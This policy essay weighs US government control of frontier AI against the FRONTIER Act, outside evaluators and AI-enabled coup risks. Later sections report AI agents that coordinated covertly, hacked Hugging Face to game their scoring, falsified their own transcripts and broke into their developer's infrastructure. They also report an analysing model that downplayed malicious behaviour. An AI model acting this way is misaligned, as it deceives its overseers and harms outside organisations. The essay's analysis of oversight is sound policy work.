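In 2025 Leicht thought securitisation would be irreversible for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. Few of the people involved want to go back once information is secret, companies depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget to protect. These forces are real, but they did not stop Congress from ending the government's nuclear monopoly.

*Locked Down* adds a reason that applies only to AI, which is that the government could use the technology itself to keep others from getting it. The government would have to keep controlling the chips, closely watching those trying to catch up and widening its lead, even as any given model got cheaper to build.

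#### Holding the chips

The United States shares control of the chip supply with other countries. A Taiwanese company makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only a Dutch company can build. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies by sharing chips among themselves and denying them to adversaries. Such an arrangement would also provide many of the mechanisms that Leicht's scenario needs.

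Washington has not always guarded this advantage either. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. A government can give up, for commercial reasons, the chips that its control would depend on.

Allies also have some power over chips, because many chips will run in data centres on their soil. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the United States was running out of sites with quick access to electricity, and that Australia could provide several gigawatts. If Washington later cut off a host country's access to the best models, that country could stop American companies from using the chips there. Leicht welcomes this because it spreads power around, and it also makes permanent American control less likely.

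#### Watching the followers

Surveillance would work best within the United States. Training a frontier model takes data centres too big to hide, and American officials can inspect one in Texas or take its owner to court.

They can't do that in China. Knowing about a Chinese training run does not stop it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect each side to be able to sabotage the other's projects. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first country to build a superintelligence could break this stalemate by gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it to stop every other AI programme by force. But that would mean overpowering a nuclear-armed state, which takes a far larger lead than any country has today.

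#### Widening the gap

The American lead has been shrinking recently, at least in hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best Chinese open models are only months behind. But the institute compared released models, so its figures could miss any advantage American companies have from unreleased ones, such as the OpenAI model that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

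A lead of a few months could still become much more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two groups on the same growth curve, with one further along. If capability doubles every year, a group that is six months ahead will always be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. But if each doubling takes less time than the last, that ratio will grow even though the lead is still six months.

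For example, suppose capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a date when it would become infinite. A leader 30 months from that date is 1.2 times as capable as a follower 36 months from it. When the leader has one month left, the follower has seven, so the leader is seven times as capable. Capability can't become infinite, but it might follow such a curve for a while if AI systems took over most AI research. Leicht's argument depends on something like this happening.

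The leader could also try to widen the gap by withholding its best models. That would slow Chinese developers only as far as they depend on distillation, and how much they do is disputed. American companies would also lose customers who pay for their research.

#### Falling costs and foreign chips

Even if the government stayed far ahead, others could still reach today's dangerous abilities later and more cheaply. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. The same trend would weaken Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, because in four years developers could match a model just above it today with about 1.6 × 10²³ calculations.

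Officials would then have to watch thousands of ordinary data centres instead of a few enormous ones. Leicht would answer that AI can do the watching. He may be right, but government control would then last only as long as surveillance kept up with falling training costs, and he gives no reason to think it always will.

China may also stop needing American-designed chips. Explaining why a pause would be risky, Leicht told ChinaTalk that China might need only a few years to build much of its own chip supply, perhaps even the most advanced chips. He added that checking on such work inside China would be extraordinarily difficult. A government hoping to control AI permanently would face the same problem for much longer.

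So lasting control over American companies is plausible, even without superintelligence. Lasting control over everyone else would require American AI to pull far ahead quickly, before China had enough good chips of its own. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest less dramatic ways of turning a temporary lead into permanent dominance, such as buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, filing patents on a huge scale, or shaping regulation. Shaping regulation could help a leading company as easily as a government.

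### Would one guarded project be safer?

Leicht fears lockdown because it concentrates power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such concentration could lead to a coup. A traditional coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to take part. A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI would need far fewer of them. It could have AI systems plan the takeover, break into opponents' networks and design weapons, while nobody else had systems good enough to detect or resist the plot. The systems could also look for legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, so a takeover need not begin with an obvious crime. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superintelligent systems. The plotters could be company executives or government officials.

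Aschenbrenner discussed a similar possibility in his 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that Microsoft's chief executive could already have his engineers use flaws in Windows to get into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that Microsoft would be shut down. That works as long as the government is stronger than Microsoft, but not if the plotters are in the government and have the best AI, because then nobody could shut them down.

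*Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible by shrinking the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause serious disruption. It praises Project Glasswing for helping defenders first, but warns that the programme lets a few people at a private company decide who can use a strategically important technology. Under lockdown, a few officials would make that decision instead.

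Nobody is close to exclusive access yet. At least two American companies have models of roughly this strength, and anyone can download a model that is a few months behind, so a plotter's opponents would have tools nearly as good. The Chinese open models that alarm security officials also make it harder for anyone in Washington to misuse a monopoly.

Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. He also wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, so that they don't simply obey whoever commands them. A strict lockdown would make equal access impossible, since the government couldn't keep its best models secret and also let defendants use them.

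Others think the greater danger comes from having too many developers. Aschenbrenner argued that a single, well-guarded American project would be harder to steal from, and that a comfortable lead would give it time to slow down and make its systems safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject such a crash programme because rivals would try to sabotage it. But they also warn that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing one capable AI agent without safeguards, which is a reason to limit how many people have access.

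One argument for a single project is that having fewer developers reduces the chance of a catastrophe. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. With twenty developers it is 33%. A single project with the same 2% risk would be much safer, unless it created a new danger, such as the people in charge using it to seize power. In this example, the single project is safer than five developers as long as the chance of that new danger is below about 8%. The two sides disagree about whether the new danger would outweigh the benefit of having fewer developers, and the example can't settle that because nobody knows the real figures.

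The sum also holds only if a single project would be as careful as each of the five. Leicht doubted this in 2025, when he warned that government involvement could turn commercial competition into a military race in which both sides cut corners. He told ChinaTalk that tight rules on public releases push companies to use their strongest models internally, where theft and loss of control are most dangerous. A secret project would keep even more of this use internal, and fewer outsiders could notice mistakes.

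A single American project would also leave the race with China in place. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that a successful coup would at least end the race inside that country, and so reduce the risk of AI itself taking over. Another replied that the international race would still drive reckless competition. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether merging the Western projects would make the race with China better or worse, or whether it would improve security against theft. They leaned against a merger mainly because they were more confident that it would concentrate power.

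## Can civilian agencies and Congress share the power?

If the main danger of a lockdown is that too few people would control the strongest AI, an obvious remedy is to spread that control among more people. Leicht makes four proposals for doing this inside government: keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers, creating an investigator for AI accidents, and passing a limited law soon. He hopes these measures would make the next overreach less tempting to officials who would rather not run AI policy.

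### How secrecy feeds on itself

Leicht worries that intelligence agencies will take over AI policy entirely, and he expects classification to speed this up. Officials classify a test, often for good reason. After that, only people with security clearances know whether a model passed it, or whether the test was any good. When the next problem arises, those people are the best informed, so they handle it too and produce more classified findings. An outside expert who disagrees can't show that they are wrong, because she hasn't seen their evidence.

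The process has begun, since the government's benchmark for new models and the threshold for covering them are both secret. But officials can get much of the same advantage without classifying anything. The White House's review framework is unclassified but unpublished, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complained that under it the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

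Congress has helped govern an almost entirely secret field before. In 1946, when it put nuclear technology under a government commission, it also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required the commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed". The committee hired its own experts and had great influence over nuclear policy for three decades. Critics thought it was too favorable to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Today's intelligence committees have a similar right to know what the spy agencies are doing, but other committees write most AI legislation.

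### The return of CAISI

Leicht's example of a civilian body that made itself useful is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which he says came back from "what seemed like a deathbed". In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their new models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year, far less than the £100 million Britain had used to start its own AI safety taskforce.

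The institute began to decline when Trump returned to office. Its director left in February 2025, and the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris included none of its staff. The press reported that planned job cuts at its parent agency, NIST, would affect the institute severely. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June, he dropped the word "safety" and complained about regulation "under the guise of national security".

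In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. By the summer of 2026 CAISI was testing GPT-5.6, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Fable 5's safeguards.

CAISI supplies evidence, but others make the decisions. The NSA's director decides which models the government's review covers, and Lutnick decided to send the June export-control letter. His subordinate Jeffrey Kessler cited CAISI's evaluation to Congress, although Anthropic says CAISI's testers thought highly of the safeguards. If Anthropic is right, involving civilian experts did not prevent the overreach, and it gave officials an expert evaluation to cite afterwards.

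The letter also came from a civilian department, so civilian control does not guarantee restraint. Leicht's argument that civilian agencies are easier for Congress to oversee is stronger. Kessler had to answer lawmakers' questions about the letter within weeks, and the press could report what he said. An NSA official could have asked to answer many of the same questions in closed session.

CAISI's future is uncertain. In June a draft bill in the House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), contained a section on CAISI, but the bill's successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), doesn't mention it. The new bill would give most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. That official could build the new system around CAISI or ignore it.

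### Protection for whistleblowers

Leicht thinks whistleblowers will matter more as the companies and the government grow closer. Officials can privately ask for changes to a model, and OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with them. If a future request were improper, the employees who carried it out would be the most likely to reveal it, but they could lose their jobs and security clearances for doing so.

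Federal law already protects employees of government contractors who report serious lawbreaking or a danger to the public, and lets them sue an employer who retaliates. But it makes exceptions for work with intelligence agencies. People who do that work can take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they generally can't sue, so they depend on the executive branch to enforce their protection. The law is therefore weakest in the part of government where Leicht expects AI policy to end up.

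California forbids retaliation against whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks from AI, and requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The June draft in Congress also had a section against retaliation, but the sponsors left it out of the FRONTIER Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because anyone could report a serious incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, although the department would not have to read reports from the public. A bigger weakness is that the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who made a report. The sponsors could easily restore the June section.

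### An investigator for AI accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. It publishes its view of the cause and recommends changes, many of them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can enforce them. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Leicht likes the model because the government would find out what had happened without the intelligence agencies "figuring it out and acting on it all by itself". He would like it even more if outside organisations had the same powers.

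The government has already tried a weaker version of this for hacking. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts. The board had no power to regulate companies or subpoena anyone, but in 2024 it embarrassed Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, by blaming its avoidable mistakes for a Chinese theft of American officials' emails. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. It did not need Congress's agreement, because Biden had created the board by executive order.

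An AI board would need its own statute to avoid the same fate, and even a statute would not fully protect it. In May 2025, Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman before the vice chairman's term had ended.

The board would also need some things that air accident investigators already have. Plane crashes are public, but a developer may be the only one to know that its model has escaped from a test, so the law would have to require companies to report such events. AI companies would also have to keep full logs of what their models did and what they could reach, just as airliners carry flight recorders. The UK AI Security Institute could count the unauthorised acts in its July test because it could review every run. Finally, the board would need a regulator to act on its recommendations. Otherwise it could only send them to Congress and to the companies that had the accidents.

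AI investigators would have an easier job than air crash investigators in one respect, because they could run the same model many times in a copy of the original test. They could then see whether a change, such as closing the internet connection, would have prevented the attack. They would need the developer's documents and model, and plenty of computing power. If the NSA had classified its findings about the model, they would also need clearances to investigate some of the most serious cases.

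The FRONTIER Act would make companies report incidents but would not create an independent investigator. Companies would report to the under secretary, who would send Congress an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2028. These summaries would not let the public learn from a particular accident the way an NTSB report does.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Leicht calls the FRONTIER Act the best idea in this Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in late July with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It replaced the 269-page June draft, which also covered workforce, cybersecurity and research, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes.

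The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and taken in more than $50 million in revenue, over the previous three years:

- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- They must publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, by the time they release it.
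- They must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- They must summarise the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The largest developers would also have to hire government-licensed outside assessors. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

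The duties on internal use respond to a problem that the government's other tools missed in July, when models attacked outside organisations during testing. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have had to report the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for its fictional target. Anthropic could argue that the model was following instructions, and the bill does not define loss of control. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models.

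Section 8 matters most to Leicht's argument. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials, including the president, could not restrict a model for that reason in any other way. If they tried, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

| | Export-control letter of June 2026 | Emergency order under Section 8 |
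|---|---|---|
| Who could lose access | Foreign nationals | Anyone, including the developer's own staff |
| What officials must explain | Anthropic said it got no details of the danger | The source of the risk and the conditions for lifting the order |
| Time limit | None | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Review by courts | Claims that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers | Constitutional claims at once, other claims only after a final order |

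Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic much more and send Congress a copy of his order within three days. But Anthropic might have had to wait longer for a judge to review the order. The secretary can begin with a provisional order. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and he has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. A final order might therefore not come until day 40 or later, and until then courts could hear only constitutional objections. The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 would have ended well before that. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June claiming that the department had exceeded its powers, might have had no case to bring.

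Officials could also avoid Section 8 by giving a different reason for their actions. The June letter was about military intelligence users in hostile countries, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic grew out of a contract dispute. Requests to delay a launch would remain unenforceable, but OpenAI accepted one anyway. The bill would also do little about officials' own use of AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

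Critics who fear that an early law would ratify executive power can point to Section 8. No existing law clearly lets officials stop a company's research or choose which Americans may use a model. Under Section 8, the secretary could do both by emergency order, since an order can cover development and can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". In return, he would have to give reasons, renew the order regularly and eventually defend it in court. That looks like a reasonable trade, given how easily the department shut down Fable 5 without such a law, but it would be better if courts could step in within days.

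### The state laws and the other bills

Three states have already passed laws regulating large AI developers. California's, in force since January 2026, makes them publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028. No other state required such audits when the governor signed it, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that matched what companies already did became law.

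The FRONTIER Act would override much of this. The June draft went further and would have banned state laws about AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours. The July bill covers only disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer law and set rules for their own use of AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, welcomed the narrower wording in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. She called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted some improvements.

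But the new override has no end date, and it would take effect before the duties that replace the state rules. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, California could no longer enforce its requirement for published safety plans, and the federal requirement would not begin until January 2028. ARI makes the same complaint about the system of outside assessors, which could take years to set up. In exchange, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules. The override still has a drawback by Leicht's own standard, because it takes power from governments outside Washington.

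In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would restrain officials more than Section 8, which lets them issue an order before a court reviews it. Getting a court order need not be slow, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

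The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on emergency shutdowns, while the FRONTIER Act combines a power to shut down models with reporting duties and limits on the president. Leicht has more reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act, because a shutdown power alone does not spread control among several bodies.

### Is a quick law better than a good one?

Leicht admits that a slower bill might be better written or more focused on safety. He still wants Congress to hurry because he expects the executive branch to gain a lot more power while Congress waits for the elections and then starts again. He also thinks laws passed late, in reaction to events, often give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did.

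Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its Section 215 let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism inquiry, and the NSA later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most people learned of this only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never authorised such collection, and Congress ended the programme that year.

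The example supports legislating before a crisis but gives little reason to legislate quickly, because the PATRIOT Act was a quick, imperfect law, and Congress took 14 years to correct that part of it. The summer of 2026 also may not have been a calm time to write a law. The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, though the sponsors had released their first draft in June.

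Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the cosponsors, shares Leicht's sense of urgency. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," he said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

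The leaders did not hurry. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by the next day, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and had apparently got no further by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

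Events since August partly test Leicht's warning about delay, and so far waiting has done less harm than he feared. The White House has kept its review framework unpublished, and an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. But the White House also chose a voluntary accord in September, and officials have not publicly imposed anything as drastic as the June export controls.

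After the elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They could write a stricter bill, perhaps without a permanent override of state laws. But Trump could veto it, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation in September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, so critics who hold out for a stronger law may have to wait until a new president takes office in 2029. This possible delay is a better argument for accepting a modest law now than the one Leicht made in August, although Trump might veto a modest law too.

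ARI's objection that a weak law could block stronger ones still applies, but Congress could address most of it with two changes to the bill. The override of state laws could begin only when the matching federal duties do, and it could expire after three years, as the override in the June draft would. Companies that wanted to keep a single national standard would then have a reason to help Congress improve it.

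Congress could also put an end date on the secretary's emergency powers. The PATRIOT Act set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. That forced lawmakers to debate them again, but they made 14 permanent.

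## Can outside evaluators do the checking instead?

Besides dividing power between Congress, civilian agencies and the security services, Leicht wants to give some expertise and authority to private organisations that test AI models. He expects intelligence agencies to say that only they are equipped to judge a dangerous model, a claim that would be hard to defend if private evaluators were already better at it than the NSA.

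Leicht believes a market of skilled evaluators could grow faster than the government's own capacity, as long as it starts while government control is still taking shape.

### How a licensed evaluator would work

The FRONTIER Act calls these bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is a government-approved private body that checks whether AI developers meet safety standards. The idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropy that accepts no corporate donations. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, states from California to Connecticut have taken it up in bills, studies and pilot schemes.

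In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the scheme covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would work like this:

1. An organisation applies to the under secretary of commerce for AI security for a licence, with a plan that sets out its tests, methods and staff. The under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
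2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it the unredacted records, systems and staff time that it reasonably needs.
3. The IVO assesses whether the developer is managing catastrophic risks adequately, including those from models it uses only internally. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same moment.
4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
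5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy.

The bill defines a model as adequately safe when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. That judgment is as much political as technical, so the scheme would give private bodies real authority, as Leicht wants.

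Failing an assessment has few automatic consequences. The developer can still release its model, and the bill doesn't expressly require it to make the recommended changes. The developer risks daily fines if it withholds access or skips a report. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and he can then issue an emergency order. A developer that passes gets a favourable report to show to customers and insurers, but no licence or protection from lawsuits.

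California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered a bigger reward. The state attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and developers could have chosen whether to use one. In the original version, a developer with a certified model gained a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. This would have attracted developers to certification, but it also gave them a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The bill stalled in committee the same year.

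Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual independent audits from 2028, while both bills are still proposals. The FRONTIER Act would replace the Illinois rule with a similar one, requiring an annual audit of whether each large developer follows its own safety plan. Little would be lost in the change if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, because the first federal audits would be due by January 2028.

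The commerce secretary's emergency powers would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the IVOs would take longer. The under secretary would have until July 2027 to write the licensing rules. If the first licence followed six months later, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that July. On this schedule, the government would have its new power for about two and a half years without the outside evaluators, while Leicht's argument depends on the evaluators coming first.

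### The White House's self-regulatory organisation

Leicht hopes to build on the White House's interest in a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. The usual model for an SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. FINRA writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An IVO has no power to do either, and is more like a company's accountant. The two could work together, as in a version the Cato Institute (2026) describes, where accredited evaluators would test models and an SRO might investigate weak safeguards.

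Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for such a body on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator*). Claims Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, said it was unclear what tests the new body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

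The plan has made little progress. Officials circulated a draft executive order, which then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September the Treasury still wanted an SRO, which by then was to answer to a Treasury official. At the end of that month the White House settled for the voluntary accord, and in early December there was apparently still no SRO.

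The law is one obstacle. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) points out that the SEC, which regulates securities, is the only federal agency with clear permission from Congress to hand powers to self-regulatory organizations. A president can't give the Treasury the same authority by executive order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also objects to the idea on constitutional grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. If other courts follow that reasoning, the government will have to supervise a private regulator more closely the more power it has.

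That supervisor would answer to the president. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that this has been true of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June. He prefers the way accountants set international standards, as he explains in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Their standards board began in 1973 as a professional club. In 2001 it became independent of the industry that funded it, with full-time members paid by a separate foundation. Government regulators can veto appointments to the board but have no other power over it.

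Gadinis also points out that the IVO idea lacks a written standard, which auditors need to audit against. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own tests. King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best*, considers this flexibility a strength because Congress would not have to set technical details that soon go out of date. But two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same company, and the company would choose which one to hire.

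### What METR and Redwood saw at OpenAI

Leicht's example of good outside evaluation is the inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The investigators were METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the dangers of advanced AI. Leicht praised that choice three weeks before they published anything.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions and written reasoning. They also had a copy of a message board the agents had improvised inside a software store. METR charged no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

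They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible test questions, because the test's designers had included software that nobody could break into in the required way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Some also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that succeeded.

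OpenAI published its own account the same day. It was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

But OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and the question of whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than a hundred, and it cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the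 report notes otherwise.

The investigators could not read all the material because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. METR caught the model making errors and describing malicious behaviour as more benign than it was. METR saw no sign that the model was lying deliberately, but could not rule it out.

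METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even when it takes no money from the company.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the access and editorial independence that air accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants to look for root causes by searching training data for similar behaviour and running experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

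The FRONTIER Act would remove several of these limits.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By invitation | Compulsory, with fines for refusal |
| Scope | Chosen by OpenAI | All catastrophic risks, including internal use |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of models | From the developer, under rules not yet written |
| First readers | OpenAI | OpenAI and the Commerce Department together |
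| Cuts to the public version | Any non-public information | Listed grounds only, and officials can review them |

The law would probably have helped most with scope, since an IVO could have traced the agents' activity into OpenAI's infrastructure. But OpenAI widened METR's access even without a law. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its private drafts, OpenAI invited the team back and more than quadrupled the number of transcripts. A company that wants credit for an independent inquiry has some reason to avoid a finding that it hid the evidence.

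### Paying the examiner

METR can refuse fees because donors support it. If evaluations were compulsory, the industry would be too big for donors to fund, so developers would have to pay. Finance has discouraging examples of what can happen when companies pay their own evaluators.

Banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Accountants had a similar problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors.

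Auditors can report much more accurately when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors hired by factories often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

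The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this. It bars developers from making payment for the annual compliance audit depend on the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the under secretary. Developers would still choose their own IVOs. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, which gives it a reason to be strict. But if only two or three IVOs existed, the under secretary might hesitate to close one because its clients would have few alternatives.

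The bill also makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This would encourage new firms to enter a risky business, but it would also remove a legal threat that the rating agencies faced. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage ratings.

Congress could copy the Gujarat scheme more closely by charging developers a levy and having a neutral body assign the evaluators. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that a self-regulatory organization could fund evaluators and testing through membership fees. A body that only collected money and assigned work would avoid some of the constitutional trouble, since it wouldn't punish anyone.

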